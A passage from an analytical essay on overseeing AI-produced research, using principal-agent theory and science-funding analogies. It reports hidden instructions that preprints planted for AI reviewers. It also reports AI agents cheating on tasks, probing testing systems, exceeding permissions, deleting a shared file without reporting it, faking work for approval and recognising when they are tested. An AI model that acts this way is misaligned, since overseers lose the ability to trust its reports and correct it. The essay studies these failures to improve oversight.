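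The table compares this second checker with a human reviewer who catches only 30% of errors but whose misses are independent of the AI's.

| Second check | Flawed papers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Human reviewer | 70 |
| AI with unrelated misses | 10 |
| AI with a correlation of 0.5 | 55 |
| AI with a correlation of 0.9 | 91 |
| The same AI, with identical misses | 100 |

The second AI beats the human unless the correlation exceeds two-thirds. Whether conferences can replace people therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. Two models from different companies might have quite different blind spots, or fairly similar ones if they learned from the same papers.

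The first check removed 900 errors in this example. But the conference now learns nothing from a clean report by the same checker, much as a funder can no longer judge from a polished proposal how hard the applicant thought. A human reviewer can still be more useful as the second reader, even if they are worse than the AI on average.

Authors who know which model a conference uses to review papers can also tailor their papers to it. Suppose that rewording a paper changes the AI's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. An author who tries ten versions and submits the best will gain about 0.77 points on average without improving the research. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found a cruder method in 17 preprints, which contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers, for example, to write only praise. ICML's trap for lazy reviewers also relied on AI models following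 instructions hidden in papers.

A conference could keep its model secret or change it often so that authors can't easily tailor papers to it, but then they also couldn't easily contest a bad decision. AAAI avoided some of the risk of tailoring by not letting its AI give scores. An author who rewrites a paper until the AI has no technical complaints may at least have fixed some real errors, which is less likely if the author is trying to raise a score. Funders that let AI score grant proposals face the same problem.

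### Is a correct result enough?

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it matters. ICLR describes correctness as mostly objective, though sometimes very hard to verify, and significance as entirely subjective. AI reviewers have made much more progress on judging correctness. Some respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI struggled to tell important problems from trivial ones, and ICLR's organizers think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions.

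In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a broader objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On this view, confirming that a proof is correct is only part of reviewing it, whether a person or a computer does the checking.

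The objection carries more weight for some funders than for others. A health ministry may be content with a treatment that works for reasons nobody fully understands, and doctors have used many such drugs. A funder of pure mathematics is paying largely for ideas that other people can use, and a correct proof that no one can follow gives them little to build on. The medalists also have a stake in this, since AI threatens the work that made them famous. Still, people often learn from a difficult result after it appears, so a proof that nobody understands this year may be understood later.

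ICLR agrees with the medalists that research ultimately serves human understanding, and says that people will never give up deciding whether a result is understandable and important. Jayaram and colleagues ask whether organizers would let AI make acceptance decisions if it reviewed papers better than people do. A conference could plausibly let AI check proofs while people judge what deserves attention, but people would still have to read the papers, and ICLR has more than 19,000.

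Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves it for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine. The choice of author matters for enforcement, because a one-year ban from arXiv hurts a scientist who needs to publish but would have little effect on Claude. The penalty therefore has to fall on whoever submitted the paper.

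## How far are AI researchers like funded scientists?

Some research that used to go to scientists already goes to AI systems. The people who direct it often cannot do the work themselves or fully judge the results, which is the same problem Congress had with Powell.

The problem matters most for alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch a leading plan for giving much of this work to AI. Developers would first build AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. The agents would then help gather evidence on whether the next generation is safe, taking over more of the research each time. Eventually they would choose the methods and assemble most of the safety evidence, while people set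 broad directions, allocated resources and evaluated the results. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, compare people's role at that stage to "a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant".

### Is checking easier than doing?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks people could probably check such work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in almost every area of research and development. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that a colleague can check in a few weeks.

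John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that people who cannot do a job usually cannot outsource it reliably either. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink, and ignores every objection. Wentworth thinks a real client would do even worse, because someone that ignorant might well hire a fool or a charlatan and never notice, and so could not fix the problem by trying again.

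Wentworth sees the same problem in ordinary shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. The discussion below the essay includes an example closer to science funding, a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the claim is true. Wentworth doesn't expect delegation to work in most cases, though he does not think it is hopeless.

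Research can be easier to check than to do and still take more time to check than an overseer has. If a project takes 10,000 hours to do and 1,000 hours to check, an overseer with 100 hours to spare cannot do either. AI also makes research much easier to produce, but not necessarily easier for people to check.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates research that people can test by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they have to judge by argument. Suppose an AI system invents a training method meant to make a model lie less. People can test whether it works in a set of trial conversations. It is much harder to judge whether a far more capable model would also be honest when the stakes were real. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith suggested automating the testable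 research first and using it to help with the rest.

### The dispute in 2026

Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, made the hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved*. A commentary from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reposted as *Jan Leike*, summarizes the plan. If developers can be confident in an AI system somewhat below superhuman level, they can use many copies of it to do thousands of years' worth of alignment research in a few months. The commentary calls this the best hope, but notes that the system must be both simple enough to align fully and clever enough to be useful.

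The testable part has seen progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods that reduced common failures, such as deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents had safety benchmarks to aim at, and Leike (2026) acknowledged in April that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

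Bowkis and colleagues think the remaining part could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of every 100 mistakes an AI system makes, and the developer trains it until it stops making those 80. The research is now better, but reviewers catch none of the 20 mistakes that remain, so they learn nothing from a clean review.

An AI system may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent that writes a test for hidden disloyalty might name the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the filename could work out that it is being tested.

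Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Christiano most about how much people can learn from failure. Physicists once believed that light traveled through an invisible aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical attempt right, but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures before then.

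Speed could make oversight harder. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that oversight breaks down at scale and that automation will speed up work on more powerful AI more than work on alignment. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a possible reason for the difference. Developers can measure more powerful AI by its revenue but have to rely on fallible human judgment to assess alignment.

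### Two kinds of agent

An AI system that does research differs from a funded scientist in ways that both help and hurt the principal.

| | Funded scientist | AI system | Does the difference help the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and reputation | Wants more grants and a good name | Has no career, and its developer may soon replace it | Mostly no |
| Fear of punishment | Can lose funding or a job | Responds unevenly to threats, but its developer can retrain it | Partly |
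| Independence of colleagues | Has rivals with their own views | Has copies that share its weaknesses | No |
| Speed | Takes months or years | Often takes hours | Only if someone can check the work |
| Number | Limited by trained people | Limited by computing power | Only if someone can check the work |
| Rerunning the work | Remembers the first attempt | Can start afresh many times | Yes |
| Records and internal workings | Keeps a notebook and private thoughts | Leaves a log of its actions and written reasoning, and its internal activity is open to study | Yes |

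An AI system's reputation is still informative, even if the system does not care about having a good one. A test of one copy is evidence about every other copy, whereas one biologist's record is weak evidence about other biologists. But the evidence goes out of date quickly as developers release new versions. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after publishing its safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

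A biologist who is told that cheating will end her career has an obvious reason to stop. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested threats on 22 AI models by giving each 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the testing system.

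This experiment would be nearly impossible with scientists, because anyone who had done the tasks once would remember them. NIH cannot find out what Capecchi would have done in 1980 with a stricter grant. With an AI system, a principal can change one condition and run everything again, or run the same task many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition reveals random mistakes, but an AI system that misunderstands a concept may make the same mistake every time.

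For the same reason, ten AI-written papers may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. Human scientists also share assumptions, but a rival with different training is more likely to notice a bad one and can build a reputation by exposing it.

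Records may be the principal's biggest advantage. When Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating, it had another AI model read each agent's full reasoning and actions. No university investigator has a complete record of what a professor thought and did. The method can miss things, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds, but it was more useful than asking the agents. All five models tested had cheated, and when asked about it afterward, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

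A log can also contain a model's reasoning about its evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which models reason about how OpenAI will grade or reward them. It also warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. One test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats on an ordinary task, which is a fairly direct measure of hidden action. The table shows six of the models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

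| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models behave very differently from one another, so a principal can't judge a model well by its developer and has to look at the model itself.

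Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than research fraud. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A person who did this might be careless rather than dishonest, but the principal would be just as unaware of it.

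Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 with cheating. The rate could also be higher in real research than in these scenarios, because models seem to cheat more when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, tried to cheat 45% of the time. Unlike the testers, researchers often don't know which tasks are impossible.

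Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable an agent is. In Kouremetis's study, models given no warning passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

### When the answer key is wrong

The best recent evidence on hidden quality comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day, and each had an answer that a computer could check but that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21.

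A funder without a physicist would have seen five sets of plausible answers and had little idea which to trust. Price would not have helped much, since Opus cost about twice as much as Astra and solved slightly fewer problems. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem, but Opus's mistakes were subtler.

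Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had failed several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected the errors, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

This will happen more often as AI systems improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 problems, and the AI never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

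| | AI is right 50% of the time | AI is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is wrong | 470 | 19 |
| Only the key is wrong | 30 | 59 |
| Both are wrong | 30 | 1 |
| Share of disagreements in which only the key is wrong | 6% | 75% |

When the weaker AI disagrees with the experts' answer key, it has nearly always made a mistake, but when the stronger AI disagrees, the key is usually wrong. A principal who keeps marking the stronger AI's disagreements as failures will reject good work and may train the system to repeat the experts' errors.

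Ansari, Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Physicists examined answers marked wrong on six well-known tests. On the three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, they blamed the AI for only 4 of 152 failures. The rest came from bad questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading, including a grader that gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different form.

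On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had marked every attempt by the audited model wrong. Nobody rechecked the answers the grader had accepted, so the review could show that an AI system was better than it looked, but not that it was worse. When answers are hard to guess, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key by chance. It could still match if the AI had learned the same mistake from the same literature. Astra seems to have memorized much of that literature, since it solved 46 of Chandra's problems without internet access.

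These results give Christiano some support. Experts could settle the disagreements once they knew where to look, and most of the AI's answers were right. But experts could already solve these problems, and Chandra and colleagues had worked to give each one a checkable answer. Even so, checking was expensive compared with the AI's work. Astra cost about $2.30 per problem, while a day of an expert's time at $80 an hour costs $640, or about 275 times as much.

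The study also did not test the parts of research that are hardest to check. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. When asked for new problems, the agents focus on details a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions rather than measurements. If they are right, AI systems are strongest at the work principals can judge most easily.

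### Does an AI system have self-interest?

Principal-agent models usually assume that agents look after themselves. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, apply this assumption to AI agents that clients hire for jobs. An agent has a type, θ, which covers its abilities, and takes an action, a, such as how much effort or computing power to use. The job produces value Z(θ, a), which also depends partly on luck. The client pays p(Z), and the agent's payoff is

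U = p(Z(θ, a)) − c(θ, a)

where c is the cost of the action to the agent. The client keeps Z − p(Z). Because the client cannot observe θ, it faces adverse selection, and because it cannot observe a, it faces moral hazard. TheoPhysEval is an attempt to measure part of θ, and Gray Swan's test an attempt to measure a.

This model, like Holmström's, assumes the client can see Z, which is too optimistic for research. Physicists with a faulty answer key have only an estimate of Z, and someone judging an argument about the safety of a future AI system may have a much worse estimate. In practice, payment depends on whether the overseer approves of the work.

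The term for the agent's effort also needs changing. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an agent and each unit of effort subtracts 1. A careful safety review wins approval 90% of the time and takes 3 units of effort, while a quick one wins approval 80% of the time and takes 1. The careful review is worth 9 − 3 = 6 and the quick one 8 − 1 = 7, so a self-interested agent chooses the quick one. But an AI system doesn't get tired or lose free time. Unless its developer penalizes long answers or heavy computing during training, the effort term disappears, and the careful review is worth 9 compared with 8 for the quick one.

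Laziness may be less of a problem with AI systems than with people, but training that rewards approval can still encourage faking. If honest work on a very hard task wins approval 20% of the time and a convincing fake wins it 80% of the time, the fake earns four times as much reward on average, even when effort carries no penalty.

In an AI system, whatever behavior the training rewarded takes the place of self-interest, and that behavior may not be what the developer wanted. Christiano points out that training a system to maximize a reward does not generally make it care about reward, and that systems with many different motives could behave equally well during training.

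The motive still affects how a system will behave later. A system that has picked up bad habits should cheat in much the same way whether or not anyone is watching. One that pursues high scores should behave well when it expects a competent grader and cheat when it doesn't. One with some other long-term goal might behave well in every test to gain influence, and stop behaving well once it has that influence.

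The evidence does not clearly favor one of these explanations. The drop in cheating after Kouremetis's warnings suggests that many models respond to what they expect the grader to punish. They could also be following instructions, but neither explanation accounts for the four models that got worse. Learning to cheat may also lead to other misbehavior. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

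Principal-agent theory applies to any agent whose behavior can depart from the principal's aims in ways the principal cannot see, even if the agent is not self-interested in the ordinary sense. But some of its remedies depend on what the agent wants or knows. The hope of another grant motivates a scientist who needs one, but there is no reason to assume it would motivate an AI system. An AI system may also be unable to judge its own ability. In TheoPhysEval, Astra, working without internet access, wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible.

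A developer can, however, change an AI system's motives directly, which no funder can do to a scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so the result may be weaker evidence about other situations.

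The developer is also an agent, with ordinary self-interest. Zhang and colleagues note that many AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes or produces, which rewards needlessly long answers. A company that sells AI research also has a reason to make its models look reliable, and it knows more than its customers about how it trained them.

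## Which ways of overseeing scientists could work for vast amounts of AI research?

Buyers of AI research need ways to check it without relying on the seller's word. Science funders have several, but they developed them for people who might finish a few papers a year. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

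Checking already seems to be slowing science down. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The time savings may be overstated, because the scientists estimated their own hours and Google sells AI, but Google has less reason to exaggerate the backlog.

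A small change can create a large backlog. Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of nine ideas a month and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 18, eight of them go untested each month, and after a year 96 are waiting to be tested.

Whether a funder's method could cope with AI research depends on three things:

- how its cost grows with the amount of research;
- what it assumes about the agent;
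- whether it works when the checker knows less than the agent.

### Expert review

If an expert takes a day to check a paper and a day costs $640, checking a million papers costs $640 million and keeps more than 4,000 experts busy for a year. A big AI company could afford this, but many fields don't have that many experts, and the ones they have would need to stop doing research.

Expert review requires few assumptions about what the agent wants, but it works only if experts can recognize the agent's mistakes. That becomes less likely as the agent comes to know more than they do.

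Experts can miss serious flaws even in other people's work. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. One researcher had found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview, using 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication.

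HAWK's reviewers were specialists, and finding an attack would have made them well known. A reviewer with one day per paper will miss much more than they did. But an attack is usually far easier to confirm than to find, so AI can help experts by pointing them to a specific fault.

### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematics is the easiest field for the principal to oversee. If the agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Nobody has to trust the agent or understand the proof, and checking each extra proof takes only some computing time.

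According to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It produced a written proof and a version in Lean. Nobody needs to retrace the agents' roughly 880,000 hours of work to know that the theorem Lean checked is true.

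Lean can verify a proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem proved is the one people care about. Suppose an AI system announces a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If the system has defined a prime as any odd number above 1, then 13 and 15 also count as twin primes, and Lean will accept a proof that is valid but worthless.

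Anyone would spot that definition, but definitions in physics can run to many pages. In July 2025, *New Member* (Washburn 2025) announced a Lean proof of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof had 9,250 lines and, Washburn wrote, no unproved steps or added axioms. Its main theorem is about an object with the property "is_pure_su3_ym". Lean can check that the theorem follows from the definition of this property, but not that the definition matches what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. Experts still considered half of the problem open in late November 2026.

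People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but reading them takes expertise. The principal would be safer writing the statement before the work begins, much as researchers who register a trial name its main outcome in advance. Otherwise a system trained to get proofs past Lean might learn to choose convenient definitions. Mathematicians could write trusted statements of well-known problems once and reuse them for every attempt, but they can't do this for unexpected results.

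Someone also has to decide whether a correct proof is enough to earn a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis had already passed formal verification when Levent Alpöge announced it on November 20, 2026. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls this historic but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will take a long struggle. It says its prize rules are based on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and it defends taking its time over the evaluation.

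The institute can take its time deciding about a prize because the delay hurts nobody. A company deciding whether to release an AI system has competitors, so it may not wait until it understands the system.

Formal proof also covers only a small part of research. Lean can check that a safety guarantee follows from assumptions about how an AI system behaves, but someone has to test those assumptions on the real system. Lean cannot check whether a drug works in mice.

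### Five physicists and one proof

In 2026 AI companies began to use outside experts as intermediaries, somewhat as governments use research councils. On October 26 OpenAI announced several results in physics, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the manuscripts.

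The Nobel laureate David Gross chairs the physics group, whose other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The group describes its work in a series of statements. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim when OpenAI approached them.

So the agent chose its own reviewers, which no research council would allow an applicant to do. It chose well, though, since Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten wrote the prize problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, and few people could be better placed to judge whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem.

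That was most of the committee's job. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones. They had not yet published any of the material, which included 1,147 written pages, and mathematicians were pressing them to do so (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A week later they put the Lean proof online, but part of the material was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

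By November 25, a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee had finished checking the first submission. It found two problems that Lean could not have caught. OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and the formal theorem it offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

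The committee left three matters open. One was the rest of OpenAI's physics material, which it released unassessed on November 25 with a warning on each item. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes Yang–Mills as only a subproblem of OpenAI's larger claims, one of which concerned the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a critic who says the construction cannot be the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The post doesn't name the critic, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's description is wrong. But this too is a dispute about whether the theorem matches its description, and people have to settle it.

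The committee also could not settle when to publish results. It favored holding them for a short, fixed period, so that readers would get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. One objection is that five people cannot find errors as fast as a whole field can. Douglas and colleagues decided that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and proposed a discussion run by a professional society. Until that discussion takes place, they will not delay releases.

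Finally, the committee could not say how it would keep up with the work it receives. Other people have also sent it work on Yang–Mills theory, and it cannot promise to review every submission. If five experts spent a month on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October 6 release, the reviews would take 155 years of expert time. Most of those problems are much easier to state than Yang–Mills, but even one week of one expert's time on each would add up to about seven years.

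### Twenty-one cryptographers and a galactic attack

On November 16 Anthropic privately shared several results on lattice cryptography with members of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and two US standards for resisting quantum computers rely on it. The panel published its assessment two weeks later.

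The panel's CIRG website lists 21 cryptographers, who serve in a personal capacity, but names no appointing body. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted on November 29 that the website did not explain how the group chose what to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

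The panel's main task was to explain how much the result mattered. Anthropic's main finding was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this doesn't break the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their lattices consist of k blocks of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack takes about

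n^(c·log n)

steps, where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had thought possible. But the standards become more secure by adding blocks, and n stays at 256. At that size, even the weakest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. CIRG calls the scale "galactic", and older attacks, themselves far beyond practical reach, need vastly less computation. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, likewise concluded that the new algorithms do not break lattice cryptography.

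CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but could not say whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. That depends on mathematics nobody has done yet, so reading Anthropic's proof more carefully would not answer it.

The panel used unnamed AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost. This made sense given that it had two weeks, but if the models were Anthropic's, the panel relied partly on the agent it was reviewing.

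The new attack exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices behind the two standards. Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attacks on systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG sees these findings as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers. How much the failed search adds to that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked, which outsiders cannot see. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased models, so nobody else can repeat the search with them. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

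### Advice without money

A research council has power over scientists because it can refuse to fund them, but the new panels have no such power over AI companies. In September, nine unpaid mathematicians formed another group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise any AI company that wants help releasing mathematical results. They plan to publish their recommendations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

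OpenAI seems to have ignored the group's first piece of advice. According to AHM (2026), an association that urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, the group's initial statement began by saying AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI then released its 722 manuscripts. AHM called the release "a demonstration of power".

The panels do have their reputations, and a company that wants the public to believe its results needs someone credible to vouch for them. That gives it a reason to cooperate when it expects good news. It has less reason to show a panel something embarrassing, so the panel may never get to review it.

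A panel with its own budget and a right to see failed attempts would be closer to the boundary organizations that Guston describes. AI companies could pay for it through a levy, as long as they did not choose its members. The panel would still have to decide which results to review, because each review would add to its costs.

### Track records

Establishing that an AI system has a good record takes little work per paper, because a test of one copy applies to all the others. The work grows with the number of versions rather than the number of papers. Suppose experts need a total of 1,000 working days to test a system thoroughly. If its developer replaces it after eleven weeks, as OpenAI recently did, about 18 experts have to work full time to finish before the next version arrives.

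Relying on a track record means assuming that the agent will do the real work the way it did the tested work. This is doubtful if the agent can tell when someone is testing it, or if the new work is much harder.

A principal who knows less than the agent can still rely on the agent's track record, as long as somebody was able to check the earlier results. For example, a funder can trust a forecaster whose forecasts keep coming true without knowing how the forecaster makes them. But it would be rash to assume that an AI system with a perfect record in mathematics is as good at judging whether its successor is safe.

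### Penalties

The threat of losing its next grant may not deter an AI system, so penalties would have to fall on the company behind it. As with scientists, penalties deter only if the loss from getting caught outweighs the gain from getting away with it.

Suppose each faulty paper does $10,000 of damage. The principal checks 1% of papers and catches 30% of the faults in those, so it finds three out of every 1,000 faults. To make the company bear the full cost of its faults, the principal would have to charge about $3.3 million for each fault it finds.

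That might work for ordinary faults. For a fault that does $10 billion of damage, the same calculation gives a penalty of $3.3 trillion, which no company could pay. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Heavy penalties would also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes, so a sensible principal would charge much less when a company finds and withdraws its own faulty work.

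### Process rules

Committing to a plan in advance, the rule with the best evidence behind it, matters even more for AI systems. A person may tire after trying ten analyses, but an AI system can easily try 100. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that at least one does so rises from 40% with ten analyses to 99.4% with 100.

A principal that knows the system ran 100 analyses can keep the chance of a false success below 5% by accepting only a result that a useless drug would produce 0.05% of the time.

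The principal usually has to trust human scientists to report how many analyses they ran, but software can record every analysis an AI system runs, at little extra cost. Software could also compare every paper's checklist with its manuscript, which nobody did for the *PLOS ONE* checklists.

People could not oversee vast amounts of AI research by reading the records. One person following the 880,000 agent-hours spent on Navier–Stokes at the speed the agents worked would need 440 working years. But a program can flag each place where a system departed from its plan, and a person with modest expertise can check those places.

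Process rules work only if the agent cannot alter the records or do unrecorded work. Compliance also doesn't show that the plan was good, since an AI system could follow a badly designed safety test exactly.

### What a sample can reveal

An auditor can learn how common faults are without checking most of the research. If a share f of outputs is faulty and a check catches a fault with probability d, then one check of a randomly chosen output finds a fault with probability fd. The chance of finding at least one fault in n checks is

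1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Checks needed if every check is perfect | Checks needed if a check catches 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99,857 |

The formula does not depend on the total number of outputs. If 1% of papers are faulty, 998 imperfect checks are enough whether an AI system has written 100,000 papers or 100 million. At $640 each, the checks cost about $640,000 in total. No other method that relies on human experts gets so much cheaper per paper as the volume grows.

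An auditor who makes 998 checks and finds no faults can also be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the papers are faulty, as long as the checks really do catch 30% of faults.

That last condition is the weak point. In the conference experiment in which only one of 79 reviews mentioned a planted flaw, d was about 1.3%. With reviewers like that, an auditor would need nearly 24,000 checks. Auditors can estimate d by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error they can think of. For mistakes that no reviewer recognizes, d is zero and a larger sample does not help. Bowkis and colleagues worry about these mistakes because they remain after a developer trains away everything that reviewers catch.

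The auditor also has to pick the papers at random, after the system has finished them. If the system could predict which papers the auditor would pick, it might do careful work only on those.

### One fault in a million

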